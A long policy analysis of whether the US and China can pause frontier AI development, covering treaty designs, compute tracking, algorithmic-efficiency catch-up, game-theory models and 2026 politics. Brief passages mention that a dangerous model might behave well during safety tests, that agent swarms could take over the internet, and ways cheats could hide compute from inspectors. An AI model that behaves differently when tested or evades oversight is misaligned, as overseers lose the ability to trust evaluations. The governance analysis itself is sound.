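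Plan A and the MIRI treaty differ on secrecy. MIRI would ban the most important research, while Plan A would make all AI research public so that every government can see what is going on. They also differ on how long to wait. Alexander worries that a deal will collapse if it goes on too long, noting that the START nuclear treaties lasted for decades but have now expired, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Those are good reasons to doubt a halt lasting decades, but Plan A also needs its deal to survive for 11 years. As insurance, it relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would put its newest data centres within the other's reach, so a country that broke the deal could expect to lose the computers it needed.

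*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how countries might hold each other back without an agreement. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one country seemed close to building AI that would give it decisive power, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with a cyberattack or an air strike. The threat of sabotage would keep any country from getting that far.

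As Barnett and Scher explain, this works only if each country can see its rivals' progress and can wreck a project before it produces a decisive advantage. AI laboratories would need security strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let rival states in. Countries would also have to guess which projects their rivals would tolerate. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under this arrangement and low under a coordinated halt, but they are not neutral, since the halt is their own proposal.

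The MIRI treaty also ultimately relies on the threat of sabotage. But it sets limits in advance and gives countries a way to show they have kept to them, which should make a mistaken attack less likely if rivals see a reason to join.

### Why compute is the main lever

All these plans depend on chips because chips are much easier to control than ideas or data, which anyone can copy. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory AI chips need. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled this supply chain and the existing chips, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed.

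CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also reports that chip manufacturing is becoming the main constraint on how fast AI companies can expand, so a limit on production would have an immediate effect. Controls might not need to reach every stage of AI development. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that strictly governing even one can be useful.

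Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. Smaller clusters are easier to hide, as these estimates from Scher and colleagues show.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
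| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Probably hard |
| 16 | 2 years | Hard |

The 1,000-chip row is the most worrying, because inspectors might miss a cluster of that size, and it could break the treaty's main limit in 12 days. Scher and colleagues also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips using sales records and other evidence. But the group says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that its estimates remain substantially uncertain.

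Inspectors who have found the chips must still work out what the chips are being used for, since the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one. Large-scale training requires many chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while running a finished model, called inference, requires them to exchange much less. Inspectors could therefore allow only slow connections between small groups of chips, which would make large-scale training impractical but leave inference possible. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits distinguished training from inference.

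*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that governments could start physical inspections immediately if they had access to the data centres. Chips that securely report their location or use would make some of these inspections unnecessary, but the treaty proposal estimates that a robust version would take two to five years to develop.

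A cheat might try to avoid large data centres by training a model on linked computers in many places. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful run of this kind so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and no government could commandeer that many in secret.

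### How better algorithms weaken compute limits

Compute limits become less effective as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. The treaty paper relies on their work and uses almost the same rate, with the compute needed falling to a third each year.

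If the leading developer stops and a rival with 10% as much compute carries on, the rival catches up once training has become ten times as efficient. Ten is 2 to the power 3.32, so the compute needed for training must halve 3.32 times, which takes about 27 months. A rival with 1% of the leader's compute needs a 100-fold gain in efficiency, which takes 6.64 halvings, or about 53 months. The general formula is *T* = *h* × log₂(1/*f*), where *T* is the time to catch up, *h* is the halving time and *f* is the rival's compute as a fraction of the leader's.

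| Compute needed halves every | Rival with 10% catches up in | Rival with 1% catches up in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (twice the 2024 pace) | 13 months | 27 months |
| 8 months (2024 estimate) | 27 months | 53 months |
| 14 months (slow end of the 2024 range) | 47 months | 93 months |
| 24 months (a third of the 2024 pace) | 80 months | 159 months |

The calculation assumes the rival has a fixed amount of compute and benefits from every improvement in efficiency. If the rival also doubled its compute every two years, the 27 months would shrink to 20. But catching up would only bring the rival to the level at which the leader stopped, and building something more dangerous would take longer.

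A halt would probably slow efficiency gains. The leading companies would stop their large experiments, and a research ban would push many of the best people out of the field. One commenter in the discussion of *AI 2040* estimates that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is roughly right, much of the progress would stop when the data centres shut down. But nobody has measured how much a ban would achieve, and the 24-month row is only an illustration.

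AI-run research could instead speed up the gains. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic suggests that the 2024 figure may already understate progress at frontier companies. If efficiency alone improved at twice the old rate, the first row of the table would apply. A hidden project would struggle to keep up that pace by itself, because AIs doing research need chips to run on. It could still benefit if others kept publishing their discoveries.

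Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. After another discovery that big, a rival with 10% of the leader's compute would need only about four more months of ordinary progress to catch up.

The treaty's own thresholds have the same problem. If training became three times as efficient every year, in a little over four years a 10²² FLOP run could produce a model as capable as a 10²⁴ FLOP run produces today. Anyone with 16 H100s could complete the smaller run in a week without permission. Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues therefore consider a research ban necessary, though they dislike it.

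The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about hidden chips. It estimates that a secret project using the untraced 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. At the 2024 rate, a project with 1.5% of a paused leader's compute would catch up in about four years. The first estimate is longer partly because a decisive advantage lies well beyond catching up. It also depends on a project with few chips making slow progress and on few useful discoveries reaching it from outside. Plan A therefore tries to make AI more capable mainly by adding chips, which governments can track, while holding back improvements in algorithms.

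One contributor to Plan A disagrees with that choice. He would rather restrict the supply of chips heavily and let research on algorithms continue at whatever pace the remaining chips allow. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

### Detecting secret research

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme into the largest in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989.

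Supporters of an AI treaty can fairly reply that the convention had no inspectors. The equipment needed for biological weapons is also much less conspicuous than that needed for frontier AI, and much of it has legitimate medical uses. The MIRI draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and forbid member countries to punish them. The number of people to watch may be manageable. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that leaks become more likely as a project becomes more important and more people learn of it, and that foreign intelligence agencies would probably discover it.

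The Soviet case is a reason not to rely too much on leaks, because outsiders took well over a decade to learn the programme's true size even though tens of thousands of people worked on it. The reply about equipment is stronger, but it only covers research that needs a lot of chips. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers could look for a new kind of AI using ordinary computers. These researchers would probably fail, especially if the ban cut them off from funding, colleagues and published work. If they succeeded, tracking chips would no longer offer much protection. Inspectors therefore have a good chance of detecting a large secret training run, but they could miss a breakthrough made by a small group on ordinary computers.

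### Approving new systems without giving away methods

If a halt is to allow exceptions or ever end, someone has to approve new models. Judging a model's safety is hard without knowing how its developer trained it, and a developer that explains its methods to inspectors from a rival country may lose its lead. Under the MIRI draft, a developer that wanted to train a medium-sized model would show its code and data to both American and Chinese inspectors, who couldn't take files away but could remember what they saw. The technical body would also have to share everything it learned with both governments. Scher and colleagues' 2026 conference version lists the loss of the American lead and the leaking of sensitive information among the treaty's drawbacks.

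The approved list of techniques reduces the problem while the halt is strict, since a developer that uses only listed techniques has few new methods to reveal. The problem returns when a developer wants to add a technique, because the technical body would have to study it first and listing it would reveal it to every other developer.

Plan A avoids leaks by making the methods public from the start. *Total research transparency would be nice* says people could then also learn which methods are frightening and stop using them. But publication also helps hidden projects, so Plan A would steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks or software designed for particular hardware. Leading companies would still have to give up their advantage, because the plan deliberately lets dozens of others catch up.

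A critic in the *AI 2040* discussion would restrict advanced methods to researchers with security clearances, and would station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant objected that if someone then discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know, and either could use it in secret. The critic agreed that this would be very bad but thought publishing the discovery would be worse.

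Better inspection technology could solve part of the problem. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which devices attached to the network record the data passing between chips. The operator commits to these records in advance, so that it can't change them later without being caught. Inspectors then check random samples in a room with no outside connection, where the equipment controls what information leaves. This would let them confirm that a data centre had run only approved models, without taking away details of how those models work. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, may eventually replace this method.

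These tools suit factual questions, such as whether someone used a chip for training, but deciding whether a new model is safe takes more judgement. The MIRI draft lets the technical body test models at supervised sites and give other countries only a summary of the results, which would protect the developer's methods. But a dangerous model might behave well during a test, so inspectors would probably also want to know how the developer trained it. A leader that refused to tell them would have to wait until testing improved.

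## Whether rivals have reason to hold back

Even a treaty that inspectors could enforce perfectly would need countries willing to sign it. Many people doubt that the US and China would sign one, because each seems better off racing no matter what the other does. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to check this.

The pessimists have in mind a prisoner's dilemma. The police question two suspects separately, and each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whether or not the other stays silent. So both betray, and both spend longer in prison than if they had kept quiet. Players in this position need something from outside the game, such as an enforceable agreement, to stop them from betraying each other.

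A stag hunt gives more reason for hope. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if the other will, and to settle for a hare if not. Both outcomes are stable (Nash equilibria), because neither hunter gains by switching alone. The hunters can therefore cooperate without being forced to, as long as they trust each other.

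Grace argued in 2022 that the AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith, who credits her, makes the point with an example of two countries.

### A worked example

Suppose Country A thinks the chance of human extinction is 50% if A builds superintelligence first, 60% if Country B does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose also that A values a world in which people survive at 1 if A leads it, 0.5 if B leads it, and 0.75 if they share it, and values extinction at 0. The probabilities come from Carlsmith, but the values are invented for this example.

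If A races alone, it gets 50% of 1, which is 0.5. If both hold back, it gets 90% of 0.75, or 0.675. If A holds back while B races, it gets 40% of 0.5, or 0.2. If both race and each is equally likely to win, A gets the average of 0.5 and 0.2, which is 0.35.

So A should hold back if B holds back (0.675 against 0.5) and race if B races (0.35 against 0.2). If B reasons the same way, believing its own project is the safer one, they are in a stag hunt. They can't both be right about whose project is safer, but their choices depend on what they believe.

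A can have reason to hold back without being certain that B will. If *p* is the probability that B holds back, holding back is worth 0.675*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 0.5*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is about 46%, and A should hold back if *p* is higher.

Now suppose both countries think AI is less dangerous. Each puts the risk at 10% if it builds first, 20% if its rival does and 2% if neither rushes. The values of the surviving worlds stay the same.

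| Country A | Country B | Value to A at the higher risks | Value to A at the lower risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0.675 | 0.735 |
| Races | Holds back | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Races | Races | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Holds back | Races | 0.2 | 0.4 |

At the lower risks, A does better by racing whatever B does, yet both would still prefer mutual restraint (0.735) to a mutual race (0.65). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it differs from the previous case only in what the two sides believe about the danger.

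Grace's own model gives a similar pattern. A player who builds loses one unit, and a lone builder takes ten units from the other player, unless a disaster destroys ten units belonging to each. Her worked example, with a 50% chance of disaster, is a stag hunt. With her payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance is below 45%. Above 90%, neither player should build even if the other does.

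Belief in the danger can therefore produce much of the restraint that a treaty would. Grace points out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand just because people know it is a bad idea. But both rivals have to hold the belief. If A believes the higher risk estimates and B only the lower ones, B will race whatever A does, and A's best response is to race too. Even when both are convinced, each needs reasonable confidence in the other, which verification can help provide.

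The belief may also have to be stronger than it now is among most experts. Grace mentions a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. Governments that accepted this estimate would be in a prisoner's dilemma in both models, at least with these invented payoffs.

### How much winning is worth

The payoffs matter about as much as the risks. If A thought a world led by B was worth 0.9 and a shared one 0.95, even the lower risks would give a stag hunt, because mutual restraint would be worth 0.931 and racing alone only 0.9. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner of the race could completely dominate the losers, and conclude that racing isn't in anyone's interest. If they are right about domination, coming second is less frightening and restraint is easier.

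Different values can bring back the prisoner's dilemma, even at Carlsmith's risks. Suppose A thinks a world led by B would be a permanent dictatorship, as worthless as extinction, and values a shared world at 0.5. Then A gets 0.45 from mutual restraint and 0.5 from racing alone. Carlsmith doubts that people worried about AI safety can ignore permanent authoritarianism, and thinks some of them have been too unwilling to admit the trade-off.

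Two racing projects may also be more dangerous than one. Suppose that either project's failure would kill everyone and that the failures are independent. Humanity then has a 50% × 40%, or 20%, chance of surviving a mutual race, and the race is worth only 0.15 to A. That is less than the 0.2 A gets by letting B race alone, so A should hold back whatever B does.

Grace found another case where a player does better by holding back against a rival that is racing. In one of her models, misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. If the rival puts all its effort into capabilities, the other player's best option is to put all its effort into safety. That player is then sure to lose the race, but half the benefit of its safety work passes to the winner. It is much less certain that real safety research passes so easily between rivals.

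Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one country to be ahead. In their model, racing improves a country's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. What matters most is how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good it is to win safely. If the winner takes everything and the countries are evenly matched, their formulas give roughly these results for one of their cases, in which both countries have a fairly clear idea of what building superintelligence would take:

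| How bad catastrophe is, relative to the benefit of a safe win | What evenly matched countries do |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Each copies what it expects the other to do |
| More than 8.9 times | Both hold back |

The gap between the countries changes this. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice. When catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader should hold back whatever the laggard does, and the laggard should race to overtake it. Opponents of an American pause fear this situation, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

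*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", where countries race even though they expect a net loss, because coming second would be worse than coming first. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work there, since they leave the payoffs unchanged. The mutual race in the worked example could be just as self-destructive. But the example has a second stable outcome, and a voluntary pause might help the countries reach it without changing any payoffs.

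### When rivals can respond to each other

In all these models, the players choose only once. Real companies and countries can speed up or slow down in response to each other, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that do. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company's capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies care only about those profits.

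Of the two strategies, racing and pacing, only racing is stable if the risk is low. In a middle range, both are stable, much as in a stag hunt. If the risk is high, only pacing is stable. When the risk is constant above the safety level, the middle range runs from (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α. Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the top speed of capability progress, α is how fast a company's profit grows with its own capabilities, and β is how fast that profit shrinks as its rival's capabilities grow.

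With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half of top speed, the middle range is 0.5 to 1. If safety advances at 90% of top speed, the range drops to 0.1 to 0.2. A much smaller risk is then enough to make pacing stable, because companies that keep pace with safety give up little growth. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, which is a good argument against treating the two purely as competitors for money.

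Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the US and China. That is a big step, since governments care about military power and survival as well as profit. Caring about lives lost in a disaster would make pacing easier, but fear of a rival's army could make it harder.

### More players, sceptical leaders and secrets

With more than two players, each needs more trust in every rival. Suppose A faces several rivals in the worked example, and the benefit of restraint is lost if any one of them races. A still needs a 46% chance that all of them hold back. If their choices are independent, A must be 68% sure of each of two rivals, or 86% sure of each of five. This supports starting with a deal between the US and China, provided they can stop others from catching up.

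A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary is a harder problem. If B sees no risk, it values racing alone at 1 and values mutual restraint and a mutual race equally, at 0.75, so it gains nothing from a treaty. If it expects to win, it prefers the race. Carlsmith notes that this kind of leader fits neither game. Other countries would have to persuade, compensate or threaten such a leader, and promising to hold back themselves would make no difference.

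Secrecy makes cheating more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that can hide a new model for a while before deploying it, which lets a cheat build up a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of risk, pacing may survive only if this delay is short enough. A company that keeps its best models unreleased for safety reasons, as Anthropic now does, should therefore find some other way to show rivals how capable those models are.

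Governments also change. Roussel and colleagues point out that a US party has to win a presidential election every four years, which can pull its decisions away from the country's long-term interest. Suppose each new government had an 80% chance of keeping its predecessor's promise to hold back. A rival that was completely sure the present government would keep its promise would be only 51% sure that the promise would survive three changes of government, and 41% sure that it would survive four. The 41% is below the 46% needed in the worked example, and a halt lasting decades would have to survive more than four changes.

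### Making a promise believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the US could convince rivals of its good intentions. The paper uses "restraint" to mean a promise that the US, if it gained overwhelmingly powerful AI, would not use it to threaten other countries' survival. This differs from a promise to slow development, but a country making either promise would have similar difficulty being believed.

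Patell and Guest find that a government can't prove its sincerity by spending money that it can't recover. An aggressive government would spend the same amount, because it would gain even more than a peaceful one from calming its rivals until it was strong enough to dominate them.

A penalty for breaking the promise is better in principle. A public pledge puts a government's reputation at stake, but American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country with overwhelming power may not care what others think. A more concrete penalty is a deposit that the US would lose by breaking its word. For example, the US could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the US broke the promise. The deposit would have to be enormous, though, because powerful AI might make today's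 large sums trivial.

A US promise would be strongest if the US made the forbidden act impossible for itself, perhaps by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and a rival would also need proof that the US was not hiding other systems.

In Patell and Guest's formal model, a possible change of government can give a rival reason to attack first. The rival holds back only if *p* ≤ *c*/*V*, where *p* is the chance that a peaceful government turns aggressive, *c* is the loss from war now and *V* is the loss from being dominated later. If domination would be five times as bad as war, a chance above 20% is enough to make the rival attack. Patell and Guest conclude that making a believable promise is very difficult if rivals are certain the US will gain the power to dominate them, but more feasible if rivals are unsure, as they probably would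 be. They suggest combining several measures, since each is weak alone.

Slowing down has an advantage over most of these signals, because losing time in a long pause hurts a country that plans to race more than one that sincerely wants to stop. But this works only if outsiders can see that the research has stopped, since a country could easily deceive a rival by pausing in public and continuing in secret. A short pause by a country with a comfortable lead also proves little.

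### Would an American pause persuade China?

Lifland and the AI Futures Project want the US to pause before any international agreement, partly to "signal seriousness to China". If talks then fail and China seems determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Amodei has called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that he warned against the US delaying alone. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly objected to a ban on superintelligence, saying that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel and colleagues).

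In the worked example, whether each side should stop depends on how likely it thinks the other is to follow. If both countries race, the outcome is worth 0.35 to A at the higher risks. If A stopped for good, it would get 0.675 if B followed and 0.2 if B didn't, so stopping would be worthwhile only if B were at least 32% likely to follow. Lifland's pause is easier to justify because it ends if talks fail. If a failed pause cut A's chance of winning the resumed race from 50% to 40%, A would still get 0.32, so the pause would be worth trying with only about an 8% chance of success.

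At the lower risks, the same temporary pause would need a 37% chance of success, and B would have a reason to cheat on any deal that followed. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how dangerous each side thinks AI is. Amodei, who is more optimistic than Lifland about alignment, says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

A leader that slows down alone may also lose little when the danger is high. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then races again, earns only 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. The risk in that example is just below the level at which slowing down would leave the leader no worse off, so the reduced danger nearly makes up for the lost lead.

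But Chinese leaders may not interpret a pause as its American supporters intend. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, quotes experts who think both sides of the American debate want to contain China and preserve US dominance. State media aren't a reliable guide to what Chinese leaders privately think, but the suspicion is understandable when proposals to slow down at home come with export controls meant to keep China behind.

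*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the US must be ready to back its offer with a threat. The model by Roussel and colleagues suggests that giving up some of the American lead could also make China more willing to hold back. When the leader was far ahead, the laggard would join a pause only if catastrophe was at least about 3.6 times as bad as winning was good, compared with 1.6 times when the countries were level. However, a smaller lead would also make the US more tempted to race.

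## How likely serious restraint is

Countries and companies can have good reasons to hold back and still never do it. For a policy to make AI much safer, somebody has to adopt it, the adopted version has to be strict enough to matter, the people it covers have to obey it, and it has to last long enough for researchers to use the extra time.

### Four conditions

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that the US and China sign a treaty, a 50% chance that a signed treaty is strict enough, a 60% chance that both countries obey a strict treaty, and a 50% chance that an obeyed treaty lasts. None of these estimates is especially pessimistic, but the chance that all four conditions hold is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 6%.

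That multiplication is valid only if each number is the probability of a condition given that the earlier ones hold, which people find hard to estimate. When they consider whether the two countries would obey a strict treaty, they tend to picture the present governments, which would never have signed it. Governments that had signed it would probably be frightened, which would make them more likely to obey.

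This can change the answer a lot. Suppose there is a 25% chance that leaders become seriously alarmed about AI. Each condition has a 90% chance of holding if they do and a 30% chance if they don't.

| | Leaders alarmed (25% chance) | Leaders not alarmed (75% chance) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one condition holds | 90% | 30% | 45% |
| Chance that all four hold | 66% | 0.8% | 17% |

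A forecaster who knew only the 45% figure would raise it to the fourth power and get 4%. The right answer is about four times as high, and almost all of it comes from the cases where leaders are alarmed. In this example, the chance that leaders become alarmed matters much more than exactly how they would then behave.

The conditions can also conflict, because countries will more readily sign a weak agreement than a strict one. In his September essay, Amodei ranked possible deals with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Combining the weapons ban's chance of being signed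 with the strictness of MIRI's draft treaty would give the odds of a deal that nobody has proposed.

Adding more conditions also tends to lower an estimate, even when it shouldn't. People rarely give any step a 95% chance, even when it deserves one, and they forget that a substitute can succeed where a policy fails. For example, a national cap on compute might survive the collapse of a treaty. Listing the conditions helps show where a policy would fail, but it is a poor way to estimate the overall probability, so it helps to look at what has happened to other technologies.

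### Technologies that governments gave up

Governments have considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Sweden began work on a bomb in 1945 and within about two decades had the expertise to build one. It gave up the option and signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, partly because of cost, public opposition and the expectation of American help in a war. This was real restraint over a weapon of obvious value, but stronger countries already had that weapon. Restraining frontier AI means stopping the leaders, and none of the first five nuclear powers has given up its bombs.

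The leaders have sometimes held back too. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to lengthen the monsoon and wash out North Vietnam's supply routes. Journalists exposed the operation, senators objected, and in 1977 the US and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against using the weather and the environment as weapons. But nobody was sure the cloud seeding had worked, so neither side was giving up much. The US also gave up little by never building the physicist Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, because it is hard to think of a military use for it.

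Some apparent examples of restraint had nothing to do with fear of AI. In the early 1990s, for example, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, such as simulating nuclear explosions. That may well have delayed AI.

Restraint is hard to count because it leaves little evidence, and it is probably more common than it looks. The weapons that countries built and the treaties that failed to stop them are well known, but the only record of a weapon nobody built may be a memo in an archive. And when a government rejects a technology because of its risks, people often assume later that it would never have worked.

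Searching for abandoned technologies creates the opposite bias. It turns up plenty of examples but doesn't show how many other technologies went ahead on schedule, so we can't tell how often restraint happens. The historical cases refute the claim that countries never give up a powerful technology, but we can't use them to estimate how likely restraint is for AI.

Past cases suggest that restraint is easier when development is slow, the payoff is uncertain and there is nothing to sell along the way, or when a single institution controls the work. None of these conditions holds for AI, since companies earn money from each new model and compete fiercely to build the next. Restraint was also easier when the public disliked the technology, and public attitudes to AI have changed.

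### The politics of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. This was a more modest request than slowing AI development, which is how ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes it. In Carlsmith's terms, they asked for brakes without asking anyone to use them yet. The limited request makes the statement weaker evidence for a coming slowdown, but it probably also explains why so many people at rival companies could sign it.

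Amodei went further on 12 September in his first essay on pacing, warning that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his call to slow down, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed. Such agreement among them would have been hard to imagine a year earlier.

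President Trump refused. He told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and called the companies' fears a hoax. Congress was divided and had no firm plan. But as Garekar points out, the same White House had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for a couple of weeks in June because it feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. It had no AI safety law to use, so it used export controls. The US government can evidently stop an AI company within days if it wants to, so a lack of will is a bigger obstacle than a lack of legal power, at least inside the US.

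Later in September Trump hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also planned a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so White House documents use "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.

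The channel could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis. It could also give the two sides some practice in telling each other about AI failures, which a treaty would require. But it doesn't limit anyone's research. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups were important.

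On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of controls. Companies should monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, including during training. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor should check it again, and a board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

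These terms do not limit the speed of development. They include no waiting period, compute cap or capability level at which a company must stop, and they create no new legal requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text includes a statement that laws might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

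The accord was easy to adopt because it wasn't strict. Still, Trump signed it only 15 days after calling the whole concern a hoax, which is a sign that positions can shift.

The public is much more worried about AI than the White House is. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll, published in October, in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which is Trump's main argument against slowing down.

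These numbers should make restraint easier to adopt, but they don't show support for a halt. The reported questions didn't ask people what they would give up for a slower pace. The public cared roughly as much about protecting workers as about human control, and a government could protect workers through retraining or limits on self-driving trucks, neither of which would slow frontier research.

### Self-interest in the companies' calls

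Sacks said that Amodei's plan smacked of "regulatory capture", in which a leading company gets the government to write rules that hold back newer rivals. He also pointed out that AI companies have selfish reasons to slow down, because they could face enormous lawsuits if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. He told them to act responsibly if their unreleased models were frightening, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

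Sacks is right that companies can slow down without permission, and Anthropic has done so in small ways. But acting alone gains little time, so a company has an honest reason to want rules for everyone. Trump's suspicion is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's. Trump found it absurd that industry leaders would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them, while Sacks thought they wanted it because it would protect them, and the same rules are unlikely to do both.

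The political scientist Dave Karpf makes a more careful case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincerely worried but thinks the worry comes second to Amodei's commercial ambitions. He argues that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it, and that everything Amodei proposed would benefit Anthropic. Karpf noted in September that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public, and Anthropic went public on 19 November. OpenAI postponed its own share sale, saying it wanted to be able to make safety decisions with confidence, though Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

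Karpf's best argument is about the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but AI evaluators wouldn't have the law and the threat of fines behind them, as bank supervisors do. If the company's backers paid them as much as its engineers earn, they would hardly be independent, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would soon apply for jobs there. Karpf thinks they would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to audit Enron.

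METR's public criticism of Anthropic's risk report is somewhat reassuring, because a captured evaluator would probably not have published it. But Anthropic decided what METR could publish. Until a law takes that decision away from companies, evaluators will be least able to expose problems when a company most wants to hide them.

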